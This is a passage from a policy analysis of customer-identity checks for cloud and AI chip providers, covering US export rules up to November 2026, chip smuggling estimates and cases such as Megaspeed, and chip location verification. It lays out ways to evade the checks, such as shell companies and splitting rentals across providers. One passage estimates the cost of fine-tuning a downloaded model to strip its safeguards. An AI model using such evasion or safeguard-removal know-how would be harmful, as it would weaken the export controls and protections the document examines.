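The researchers did not buy the companies, so some firms might have asked for documents later. Many others never replied, and some of those may have ignored the request because it looked suspicious. The results still point to two problems for cloud checks. Businesses may neglect a duty that costs them sales, and even a conscientious cloud provider may receive genuine incorporation papers for a company whose owner nobody ever identified. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition notes that company ownership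 information is often not public, so the provider may have nothing to compare the customer's answers with.

### How far the comparison with banks holds

NSTAC looked for data comparing the two industries and found none. It concluded that verifying foreign customers was "unlikely to decrease" the abuse of American infrastructure, partly because the most capable attackers could pose as Americans. Opponents often cite this conclusion, but it is informed opinion more than a measured result, because it comes from a committee of industry executives and rests on briefings, some of which favored the checks. The committee also reported that some financial-sector representatives considered their own KYC of limited use.

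Banks have advantages over cloud providers in checking their customers. ITIF points out that a bank sees the content of a transaction, while a cloud provider generally cannot see what its customer is computing. American banks also have legal protection when they report a customer in good faith, which the proposal did not offer cloud companies. According to Voci, banks' identity checks are based on international agreements and shared standards, whereas foreign cloud companies generally don't verify identity. A customer who wants to avoid an American provider's checks may therefore be able to use a foreign provider instead.

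In other respects, large chip customers are easier to check than bank customers. A money launderer can divide $10 million among a thousand accounts and still have $10 million. A developer could move a half-trained model from one provider to another, but it would still need 48,000 H100s at each provider to finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 60 days.

The number of customers also matters a lot. Suppose a check wrongly flags 1 percent of honest customers. With ten million accounts, it produces 100,000 false alarms, which can easily hide the few real offenders. With 500 accounts, it produces five, few enough to investigate properly. Pol's 0.1 percent comes from a system that covers an enormous number of customers and payments, so it is weak evidence of whether a provider could identify its 500 largest customers.

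The shell-company results are more relevant to those customers, especially when the aim is to enforce export controls. A provider can easily see that a company is renting 2,300 chips, but it still has to find out who owns the company. A provider that refused a customer of INF Tech's size would lose about $100 million a year, whereas a firm that forms companies loses only a modest fee when it turns a customer away. The provider would therefore have a much stronger reason to accept the customer's papers without asking further questions. Rules that rely on providers to check ownership would need outside audits and fines large enough to outweigh a contract of that size.

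## Rules on chip customers from 2021 to November 2026

From 2021 the US government planned to make cloud companies verify the identity of all their foreign customers, but it never put that requirement into force. The rules in force are export controls on AI chips, which depend on where a customer is headquartered and who owns it. The latest rule, from November 2026, extends these controls to companies that rent chips as well as those that buy them.

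### The customer checks that never took effect

President Trump signed an order on malicious cyber activity on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, sometimes through resellers abroad, and abandoning them before investigators could identify who had rented them. The order directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer. It also let the department ban or restrict accounts for a particular foreigner or a whole country whose residents often used American servers in attacks.

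In October 2023, an executive order from President Biden extended these plans to AI. It told the Commerce Department to require reports on foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the requirement would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP on a very large cluster.

Biden's order also applied to companies that owned their chips. Anyone who acquired or possessed a cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second had to report its location and computing power to the government. That takes between 50,000 and 100,000 H100s, depending on the numerical precision used. The requirement was a modest version of the chip register that some supporters want. Unlike the cloud rules, it covered American companies.

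In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that combined the cloud duties from both orders. Each provider would have needed a "customer identification program", a written procedure for collecting customers' details, verifying them and dealing with people it could not identify. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have needed one too, and the US provider would have had to drop a reseller that did not comply. A provider with a good program for detecting abuse of its servers could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks. The proposal also set out how the Commerce Secretary would use the power to impose "special measures", meaning bans or restrictions on accounts.

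Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, which ended the reports from cluster owners and removed the basis for the cloud companies' reports on training runs. The identity checks rest on an order Trump issued in 2021 and left in place, so Commerce could still finalize that half of the proposal. It had not done so when the CNAS fellow wrote in 2026 that cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers.

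### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in the last week of the Biden administration. Exporters already needed a license to send advanced chips to China and a number of other countries. The new rule would have extended that requirement to every country, with exceptions. According to the National Law Review, it covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, a threshold less than a third of the H200's score.

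Close allies faced few limits, and arms-embargoed countries remained closed to chip exports. Most countries fell between these groups and would each have had a quota of 790,000,000 TPP, or roughly 50,000 GPUs, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025).

The Diffusion Rule was not called a KYC rule, but it would have led to a good deal of checking. Data-center operators could have avoided the quotas by becoming "validated end users", which required vetting by BIS. BIS also published a list of warning signs for companies to look out for, including cloud providers whose customers were training large models.

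Exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On May 13, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster mentions protests from the industry and US allies. The rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS removed most of it in November 2026.

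Some customer checks outlasted the Diffusion Rule. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, even if the chips are going somewhere else. After doubts arose about whether this requirement had lapsed with the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance on May 31, 2026, confirming that it had not (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, 2026). In separate guidance, BIS warned exporters that they might need a license to supply a foreign cloud provider if they knew it would train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China or another arms-embargoed country.

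The Trump administration also imposed many of the Diffusion Rule's KYC requirements on individual deals, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). For example, when it approved large chip sales to certain Middle Eastern countries, it said the licenses would carry "rigorous security and reporting requirements". A company negotiating such a license may face checks as strict as those in the abandoned rule, but outsiders cannot easily see what they are.

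### Conditions on chip sales to China

BIS published the conditions in its January 2026 rule on H200-class chips. Exporters must file a set of certifications if they want BIS to consider a sale to China on its merits instead of presuming a refusal. Several protect American supply. The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received, and the exports may not delay American orders. An independent US laboratory must also test each shipment, or a sample of it, to confirm that the chips are no faster than the exporter claims.

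Other certifications concern who will use the chips. The exporter has to obtain a description of the buyer's KYC procedures and send it to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The procedures must prevent remote access by military and intelligence users, weapons programs and companies on the Entity List. The exporter also has to describe the physical security at the site.

If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify that nobody will pass the weights of a model trained on them to a user the application did not name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this condition would stop the buyer's customer from publishing an open-weight model trained on rented chips, since no application could name everyone who might download it. Egan and Heim's scheme, by contrast, tracks only computing time.

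The conditions depend on the exporter vouching for the buyer and the buyer vouching for its own customers, though all of them want the sale to go ahead. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the relevant details but does not specify how. It expected 100 more license applications a year and 28.3 more hours of work in total, or 17 minutes per application. That estimate is hard to believe, because 17 minutes might be enough to fill in the form but not to find out who a Chinese data center's customers are.

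The rule is also, oddly, stricter on Chinese companies abroad than at home. Case-by-case review applies only to buyers located in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wanted H200s for its office in Singapore, BIS would apply a presumption of denial.

### How the November 2026 rule covers rented chips

Until November 2026, that company could simply rent the chips from someone else's data center instead. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

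The new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a license to supply chips to a data center, depending on who will use them. BIS calls this "a logical extension of existing controls". The rule keeps part of the old position, because it does not treat every rental as an export.

The rule regulates "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors", which are the same chips that earlier rules covered. According to a footnote, Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, replaced the terms "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which is unusual for a Commerce Department regulation.

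The main provision, a new section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a company to get a license to export advanced chips, send them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country. The requirement applies if the company has "knowledge" that the chips will be used in a data center that will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Group D:5 country. BIS will decide on applications case by case.

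The rule restricts companies tied to certain countries and is not a general identity check. A French or American company doesn't need a license under section 744.24 to rent any amount of computing power, whatever it intends to train. The rule would do nothing about a dangerous model built in Texas, though domestic models were one of the supporters' main concerns.

The rule's text covers data centers "wherever located" and applies according to the customer's home country, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the restrictions as applying to data centers in embargoed countries. Data centers inside the United States may be an exception, because BIS's summary refers to "overseas data centers" and an American cloud company that buys chips domestically has not exported them. A Chinese company that rents those chips over the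 internet would therefore appear to fall outside the new section.

Suppose a Japanese cloud company orders 2,000 H200s from an American supplier and plans to rent 500 of them to a start-up in Shanghai. The 500 chips come to 7.9 million TPP, so the supplier doesn't need a license under section 744.24. If the company plans to rent out 1,000, the total is 15.8 million and the supplier needs a license, provided it knows about the plan. The same rules apply if the start-up signs the contract through a subsidiary in Dubai, because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in Shanghai.

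If the Japanese company starts with 500 and adds another 500 a year later, the American supplier has done nothing wrong, but the Japanese company needs a license for the change of use. The United States claims this authority over a foreign business because the chips remain subject to its export regulations after the sale. They remain subject even inside a foreign-made server. Foreign products with only a small share of American parts normally escape US export controls, but Morrison Foerster points out that this exception does not apply here.

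#### What a supplier has to know

In export law, a company has "knowledge" of something if it is certain of it or aware that it is highly probable. Officials can infer this awareness if the company deliberately ignored or avoided the facts. A supplier therefore cannot protect itself by asking no questions, but if it asks sensible questions and the customer lies convincingly, it may not have the knowledge that would require a license.

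BIS also requires "robust due diligence" from data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters. They must look into direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in the listed countries, which could mean tracing ownership through several layers of companies. Operators will have to learn something about customers the rule does not target, as they would have with Americans under the 2024 proposal, but this time a size threshold should exclude many small customers.

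How many customers the threshold excludes depends on how operators add up the TPP. BIS's summary refers to supplying "companies", while its description of section 744.24 refers to "an entity". If the threshold applies to each customer separately, an operator can concentrate on the few that rent hundreds of chips. If it applies to all customers from the listed countries together, 100 Chinese customers with eight H200s each would exceed it, and the operator would have to find out who owns even small accounts.

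Operators also have to count "linked data centers" together toward the threshold. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. Without this provision, the Japanese company could have stayed under the threshold by putting 500 chips in Osaka and 500 in Tokyo and connecting them. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power used by customers from the listed countries. It also lists the threshold and the the method of adding up sites as issues to raise with BIS.

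#### The exemption for recommender systems

Section 744.24 exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those online retailers and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show people. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could matter a great deal to companies like ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, because recommending videos to a billion people takes a lot of computing power.

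Chips used to recommend videos can also train a language model, so the operator has to know what its customer is doing as well as who the customer is. Cloud companies told Commerce in 2024 that they generally can't see what their customers are doing. They could ask for a written promise, or look for the traffic patterns that Heim and Egan described. A company that recommends videos and trains language models on the same cluster would be harder to assess, especially since recommender systems need training too.

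### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

BIS set the threshold far below the size of the largest training runs. Reaching it takes 758 H100s or H200s, less than 2 percent of the cluster in Heim and Egan's estimate. The Perkins Coie quota figures give almost the same count, since 790,000,000 TPP for 50,000 chips is 15,800 TPP per chip, which puts the threshold at 760 chips.

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold of 12,000,000. Nvidia lists the B200, the chip in Tencent's Japanese deal, at about 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That gives it a TPP of 36,000, so about 333 chips reach the threshold. Nvidia announced a training speed of 35,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers for its Rubin chip. That would give it a TPP of 140,000, so 86 chips would reach the threshold, slightly more than the 72 that Nvidia puts in one rack.

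Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP by 16 gives 750,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, the bit length that Heim and Egan's estimate implies. At 40 percent of peak speed, the cluster would perform 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. Developers can also train with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the speed of an H100, H200 or B200 without changing its TPP.

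| Training run | Time at the threshold, 16-bit | Time at the threshold, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| The imaginary company's model, 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 231 days | 116 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.1 years | 193 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10.6 years | 5.3 years |

A Chinese company that stayed just below the threshold could not realistically complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at one data center, but it could still train a useful model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with the same arithmetic speed. The same training would take about five months on 758 H800s.

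BIS wants to limit running advanced models as well as training them, because it says running them could support cyber-espionage or weapons development. At 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the imaginary company's model could write about 1,500 answers of 1,000 tokens every second, or 130 million a day. The real number would be lower because memory limits inference, but still enough for a large commercial service or many automated hacking attempts.

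The threshold measures the capacity a customer can use at any moment, whereas Egan and Heim would keep a running total of the computing used. The threshold is easier to apply, because an operator only has to count chips. But it treats a customer who rents 700 H200s for a week the same as one who keeps them for three years, although the second does about 150 times as much computing.

BIS's January 2025 Diffusion Rule had an exception for small orders that let most buyers have more than twice the new threshold every year. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, an earlier Wiley alert, describes these as amounts that "do not present significant national security risks". The exception was never meant for Chinese companies, so the figures are not strictly inconsistent, but they suggest that BIS's view of the risk depends more on the customer's nationality than on the amount of computing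 power.

The exact threshold makes little difference for the cases that prompted the rule. Tencent's 15,000 B200s have a combined TPP of 540 million, 45 times the limit. INF Tech's roughly 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia would total nearly seven times the limit if each had the same TPP as a B200.

### Deadlines and five more countries

Section 744.24 took effect on November 19, 2026. Data centers already supplying more than the threshold amount to companies from the listed countries have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, or they may "face future export restrictions". An operator that depends on regular deliveries of new American chips would take this threat seriously, even if it doubted that the United States could penalize it for chips it already had.

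Those doubts may have some basis. The law firm Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centers that previously served such customers. For years, operators could cite BIS statements that remote computing was outside the export regulations.

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The requirement applies regardless of the 12,000,000 TPP threshold and of whether the buyer has Chinese customers. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can.

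The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against governments that tolerate evasion. The rule also gives chip factories fewer ways to show that a design from a company in a restricted country is not a controlled AI chip. Someone who cannot buy or rent Nvidia's chips might otherwise design a substitute and have it made abroad.

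BIS issued the 132 pages of rules without asking for comments first, relying on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The rules already apply, and the public can comment on them until January 19, 2027. In 2024, Commerce asked for comments first, received almost 500 and never finished the rule. Issuing the rules first avoids that outcome, but operators have to start changing contracts and separating customers before they know whether BIS will keep the threshold or clarify how to calculate it.

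### Bills in Congress and rules elsewhere

The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce clear authority to control remote access to chips. The department could then regulate a rental directly, without connecting it to an earlier shipment, which might close the apparent gap for data centers on American soil. The bill would also make the legal argument over BIS's earlier opinions less important. The House passed a version in 2024 that expired in the Senate, then passed the bill again in January 2026 and sent it back to the Senate. Commerce based its November rule on the 2018 law, not on this bill or a second one, the Cloud Security Act.

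Neither the rules in force nor the Remote Access Security Act would create the check on all large customers that Egan and Heim proposed. California's SB 1047 came closer, since it would have required operators of large clusters to carry out such checks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

No other country appears to require chip sellers or cloud companies to verify customers because of how much AI computing power they use. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship high-performance American AI chips, but this rule does not cover people who rent the chips in Malaysia. China's Cybersecurity Law requires many internet companies to record their users' real identities. That duty is much broader than anything the United States has adopted, and it does not depend on how much computing a customer does.

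## Whether identity checks reach the actors they target

Before November 2026, a Chinese company could get access to restricted AI chips by renting them abroad, which was generally legal, or by smuggling them in. Identity checks are supposed to close both routes. They also have to work against governments, which can give a front company genuine documents, and against small groups that need very little computing power.

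### How many chips smugglers get into China

The usual starting point is the estimate in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The paper simulates two smuggling routes many times, drawing each uncertain number at random from a plausible range. On one route, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and ship them to China. On the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company outside China, buy in bulk from server makers and send part of the stock to China. The paper also reports 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. These implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it calls the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

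Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a newer estimate, covering the period to the end of 2025. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that converts other chips to H100s by their speed on 8-bit numbers. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and the median would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI used two methods. The first added up public allegations about chips leaving legitimate supply chains, discounted them for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled the result up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by their likely sales, which gave a median of 700,000.

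This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Epoch AI scaled up the known cases by assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, a guess influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Many of the inputs to the gray-market method come from CNAS. Two disputed cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, also account for nearly 90 percent of the computing power in the list of alleged diversions. A single case can change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimates 452,000 H100-equivalents, raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 in response to news of the Supermicro charges.

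Customs records provide evidence on smuggling that is independent of court cases and interviews with smugglers. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Two countries' trade figures often disagree, but a gap this large is consistent with large-scale smuggling. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 130,000 H100s at $25,000 each. *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of work by the research firm of that name, puts the restricted Nvidia chips reaching China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. That is enough power for about a million H100s, if each uses 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling.

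Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and argued that servers weighing nearly two tons are easy to track. Quartz reports that a Commerce Department under secretary contradicted him. The number of smuggled chips remains very uncertain, but the evidence suggests it is at least in the tens of thousands.

### What a check would have found in the smuggling cases

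In the largest American case, federal prosecutors indicted several Supermicro employees. The prosecutors allege that the employees sent $2.5 billion of servers to a go-between, which passed most of them on to China through brokers, including $510 million worth in April and May 2025. When Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026, no court had tested these charges.

Prosecutors also allege that the go-between had nowhere to store or use so many servers. If so, a visit to its premises or a question about its electricity supply would have exposed it. But a rule requiring the seller to check its customers might have left the check to the people accused of running the scheme, so someone outside the sales chain would have had to do it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eventually put a hold on shipments to the go-between, long before the indictment.

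Even an outside inspection can fail. A broker who called himself William told reporters about a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia's staff had to inspect the installation in person, yet Epoch AI counts the chips among those smugglers diverted. The owner can move a server after an inspector has confirmed its location.

Other cases are smaller. A plea deal with Hao Global indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. Another case concerns 400 older A100 chips and a company called Janford Realtor. Because that name suggests a real estate business, a seller could have questioned its interest in data-center processors without a beneficial-ownership database. Fortune (2026) reported in May that prosecutors had until June to decide on formal charges against three more suspects.

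A basic identity check would have caught few of these buyers, because the company placing the order usually exists. In press reports collected by CNAS, most of the Chinese sellers said they used overseas shell companies and several distributors. Some shipments were labeled as tea or toys. The shell-company experiment showed how easy it is to set up such firms without anyone finding out who owns them. Asking what a buyer would do with the chips looks more useful than asking for its name.

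Checks can also help prosecutors pursue buyers who lie to get past them. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it prosecutes fraud, and in early 2025 it charged three people in a case involving $390 million of servers. If a seller has asked who will use its servers, a false answer may give local prosecutors a case that the export violation alone would not.

### Megaspeed

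Bloomberg reported that by November 2025 Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs worth at least $4.6 billion, while Nvidia had found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so might be in China, but the count could also have missed equipment in storage or in transit. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of them went to China.

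The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, American agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

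In November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion, the movement of controlled chips to people or uses the rules forbid. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not state that any diversion had occurred.

Megaspeed says it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and cooperated with the inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to conduct a census of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offenses over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. Singapore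 has barred her from returning, and the police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Some US officials suspect that Huang has ties to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies.

A seller that checked only names and addresses would have found little wrong with Megaspeed. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) reports that, according to company filings, Megaspeed belongs to Swiftdata, another Singapore company, and both firms list the same two Singapore citizens as their only officers. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, studied the ownership chain further and concluded only that the ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

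Megaspeed's accounts look much stranger than its list of officers. Its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and it had no revenue in 2023. A bank would ask such a customer where the money came from, and Egan and Heim's high-risk profile includes unclear funding for the same reason. The answer might have been innocent, but a seller should have asked before shipping billions of dollars' worth of chips. After shipment, only regular counts of the chips could show whether they had stayed in place.

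### Buyers with a government behind them

Military and state research buyers may need far fewer chips than a big technology company. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and the defense industry. They got the chips through obscure intermediaries, as part of larger contracts.

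Even if all 56 chips were H200s, they would total about 7 percent of the November 2026 rule's threshold, so a check that starts at a high compute threshold would not apply to them. The final sale took place inside China, where no American rule could make the seller question the buyer. The last realistic chance to stop these chips was at a distributor outside China, where they were probably a small part of an ordinary order.

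Screening against the Entity List catches state buyers that use their own names, and some do. Tan cites at least eleven state-linked Chinese organizations that sought restricted American technology through cloud services. But a government that wants to hide its involvement can use a company with real employees and a real business, and it controls the registry a foreign seller would check. Chinese police are also unlikely to help, since selling export-controlled chips is legal in China.

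Identity checks therefore can't be expected to keep a few dozen chips from a military laboratory. They have a better chance against a state project that needs tens of thousands, because purchases on that scale leave traces in company accounts, customs records and electricity use.

### Companies that rent chips abroad

Renting may have given Chinese companies more computing power than smuggling did. ChinaTalk estimates China's supply by source:

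| Source of computing power | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |

The figure for rented chips is the least certain. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million. The top of that range is her estimate of everything available to rent worldwide after American AI companies have taken their share, and she considers the low end more likely. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none would answer.

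Identity checks should work best for these customers, which include well-known companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba and had little reason to hide while renting was legal. A ChinaTalk article calls for a KYC rule because it would let the government learn how much computing power Chinese companies use, even if it stopped nobody. The unfinished 2024 proposal would have supplied much of that information.

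There are early signs that the November 2026 rule affects this market. Shortly before BIS issued it, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were contacting data centers abroad to reserve capacity, though Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) notes that the story relied on three unnamed people. SemiAnalysis has since counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers delayed or canceled, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Companies that expected to evade the rule easily would have had less reason to delay or cancel deals. But the figure covers only the first few weeks, and some of the delayed deals may go ahead once BIS grants licenses. Identity checks may also become less effective over time, because customers that are now openly Chinese will have a reason to hide who they are if they lose access.

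### How much checking BIS can do

BIS had a budget of $191 million for all its work in 2025, and the White House asked for $313 million for the 2026 fiscal year. BIS had about $55 million a year for enforcement, while CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three reported deals. Tan notes that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, has found BIS short of resources for its work on physical chips alone, and the new rule adds rented chips to that work.

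American agents had visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive by June 2025, but BIS did not put the company on the Entity List until 17 months later. The criminal investigation or caution about evidence may explain part of that delay. Still, Megaspeed was one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia, and BIS could not give the same attention to hundreds of smaller ones.

Most of the checking therefore falls to the companies that sell and rent chips. They know the market better than BIS does, but they lose money when they turn a customer away. A larger BIS budget would help mainly by making BIS more likely to catch sellers who don't check their customers.

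### Getting around a check that works

Even if every provider checked its customers honestly and correctly, a Chinese company could rent 700 H200s from each of ten unrelated providers. Each rental would be below the 12,000,000 TPP threshold, but the total would be more than nine times the threshold. The company could use the chips to run thousands of copies of a finished model or many smaller experiments. It could not easily train one very large model, because the chips would have to exchange updates constantly. Detecting this would require providers to compare customer lists, as Egan and Heim proposed, or to report them to someone who could compare them.

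A customer can also use chips that no American company sold. Checks on Nvidia's customers don't cover Huawei's processors, which account for much of the Chinese-made computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate. For now this alternative is limited. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips.

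Chip manufacturers also need to check who their customers are. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes allegations that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced semiconductors. If the allegations are true, Huawei may have obtained more chips through this one failure at a manufacturer than all the smugglers in CNAS's estimate supplied.

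Better algorithms gradually weaken any fixed threshold. A cluster just under the November 2026 threshold would need 10.6 years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, using 16-bit numbers. If developers halved the compute needed for a given capability each year, training an equally capable model on that cluster would take about 16 months after three years of progress and about four months after five. BIS could lower the threshold to keep up, but a lower threshold would apply to many more ordinary customers.

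### Small groups with a downloaded model

A small criminal or terrorist group has no need to train a large model if it can download one. Suppose it takes an open-weight model with 70 billion weights and fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of text, to remove its safeguards or teach it a specialty. By the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per weight per token, this takes:

6 × 70 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

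An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent of that speed, eight H100s would finish in 3.7 hours and cost about $150 at Heim and Egan's price of $5 per chip-hour.

Eight H100s fit in one server and have a combined TPP of about 127,000, or 1 percent of the November 2026 threshold. Under a scheme that counts total compute, the group could repeat the job more than two million times before reaching 10²⁶ FLOP. A provider would see a customer renting one server for an afternoon, which university laboratories and start-ups do every day.

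The actual job could be even smaller. Eight H100s don't have enough memory to adjust all 70 billion weights by the usual method, so the group would probably train a small set of additional weights instead, which also takes less computation. After training, the group might not need a provider to run the model, because a version compressed to 4 bits per weight takes up 35 gigabytes and fits on two high-end gaming cards.

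Checks set for large training runs therefore miss people who misuse published models. A light identity check on every cloud account would at least give the police a name if they later traced an attack to a server. It would also bring the loss of privacy and the paperwork that critics of the 2024 proposal described, and a group willing to commit serious crimes could evade the check by using a stolen identity or buying the gaming cards.

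Checks may still catch a small group that rents a large cluster to build its own model or to run a downloaded one on a huge scale. But a single server with eight H100s can produce up to twenty 1,000-token answers a second from a 70-billion-weight model, so a modest automated hacking campaign might never attract attention.

### Tracking the chip as well as the customer

Customer checks are weakest after the first sale, so several proposals would add checks on the chips themselves. CNAS recommends that chip designers add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China, and that BIS require regular proof as a condition of export.

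The method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. For example, a server in Singapore could test a chip that is supposed to be in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond and the signal has to travel both ways, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds can be no more than 750 kilometers away. The Chinese province of Hainan is roughly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

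A slow reply is harder to interpret, because ordinary network delays can cause it. The method also depends on the chip keeping its key secret, since anyone who extracted the key could give the right answers from another computer in Johor. The method can establish only where the chip is. A chip in Malaysia would pass every test even if a Chinese company were renting it, so BIS would still need customer checks for renters.

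Location checks, though, would catch much of the smuggling that identity checks miss. If the Supermicro servers had been required to report their location every week, the first ones sent to China would have failed the check within days. Regular reports could also have shown whether Megaspeed's 50,000 unaccounted-for GPUs were still outside China. Chips that have already been smuggled would be harder to cover, because their owners would not install the software.

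The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025, would make location verification mandatory for high-performance AI chips. The Trump administration's AI plan also directs officials to explore the idea, according to the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for it. CNAS thinks BIS could impose the requirement through export licenses without waiting for Congress. Since November 2026, exporters have generally needed a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries.

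Nvidia has objected to building backdoors and remote "kill switches" into its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them and that foreign customers would stop trusting American hardware. The risk of hacking is a much stronger argument against a kill switch than against a check of a chip's location. Nvidia had built optional location software by the end of 2025, so it evidently considers the basic method workable. Its argument about trust is harder to dismiss, because a Malaysian data center might reasonably dislike a chip that regularly reports to a server under American control, even if it only sends proof of its location.

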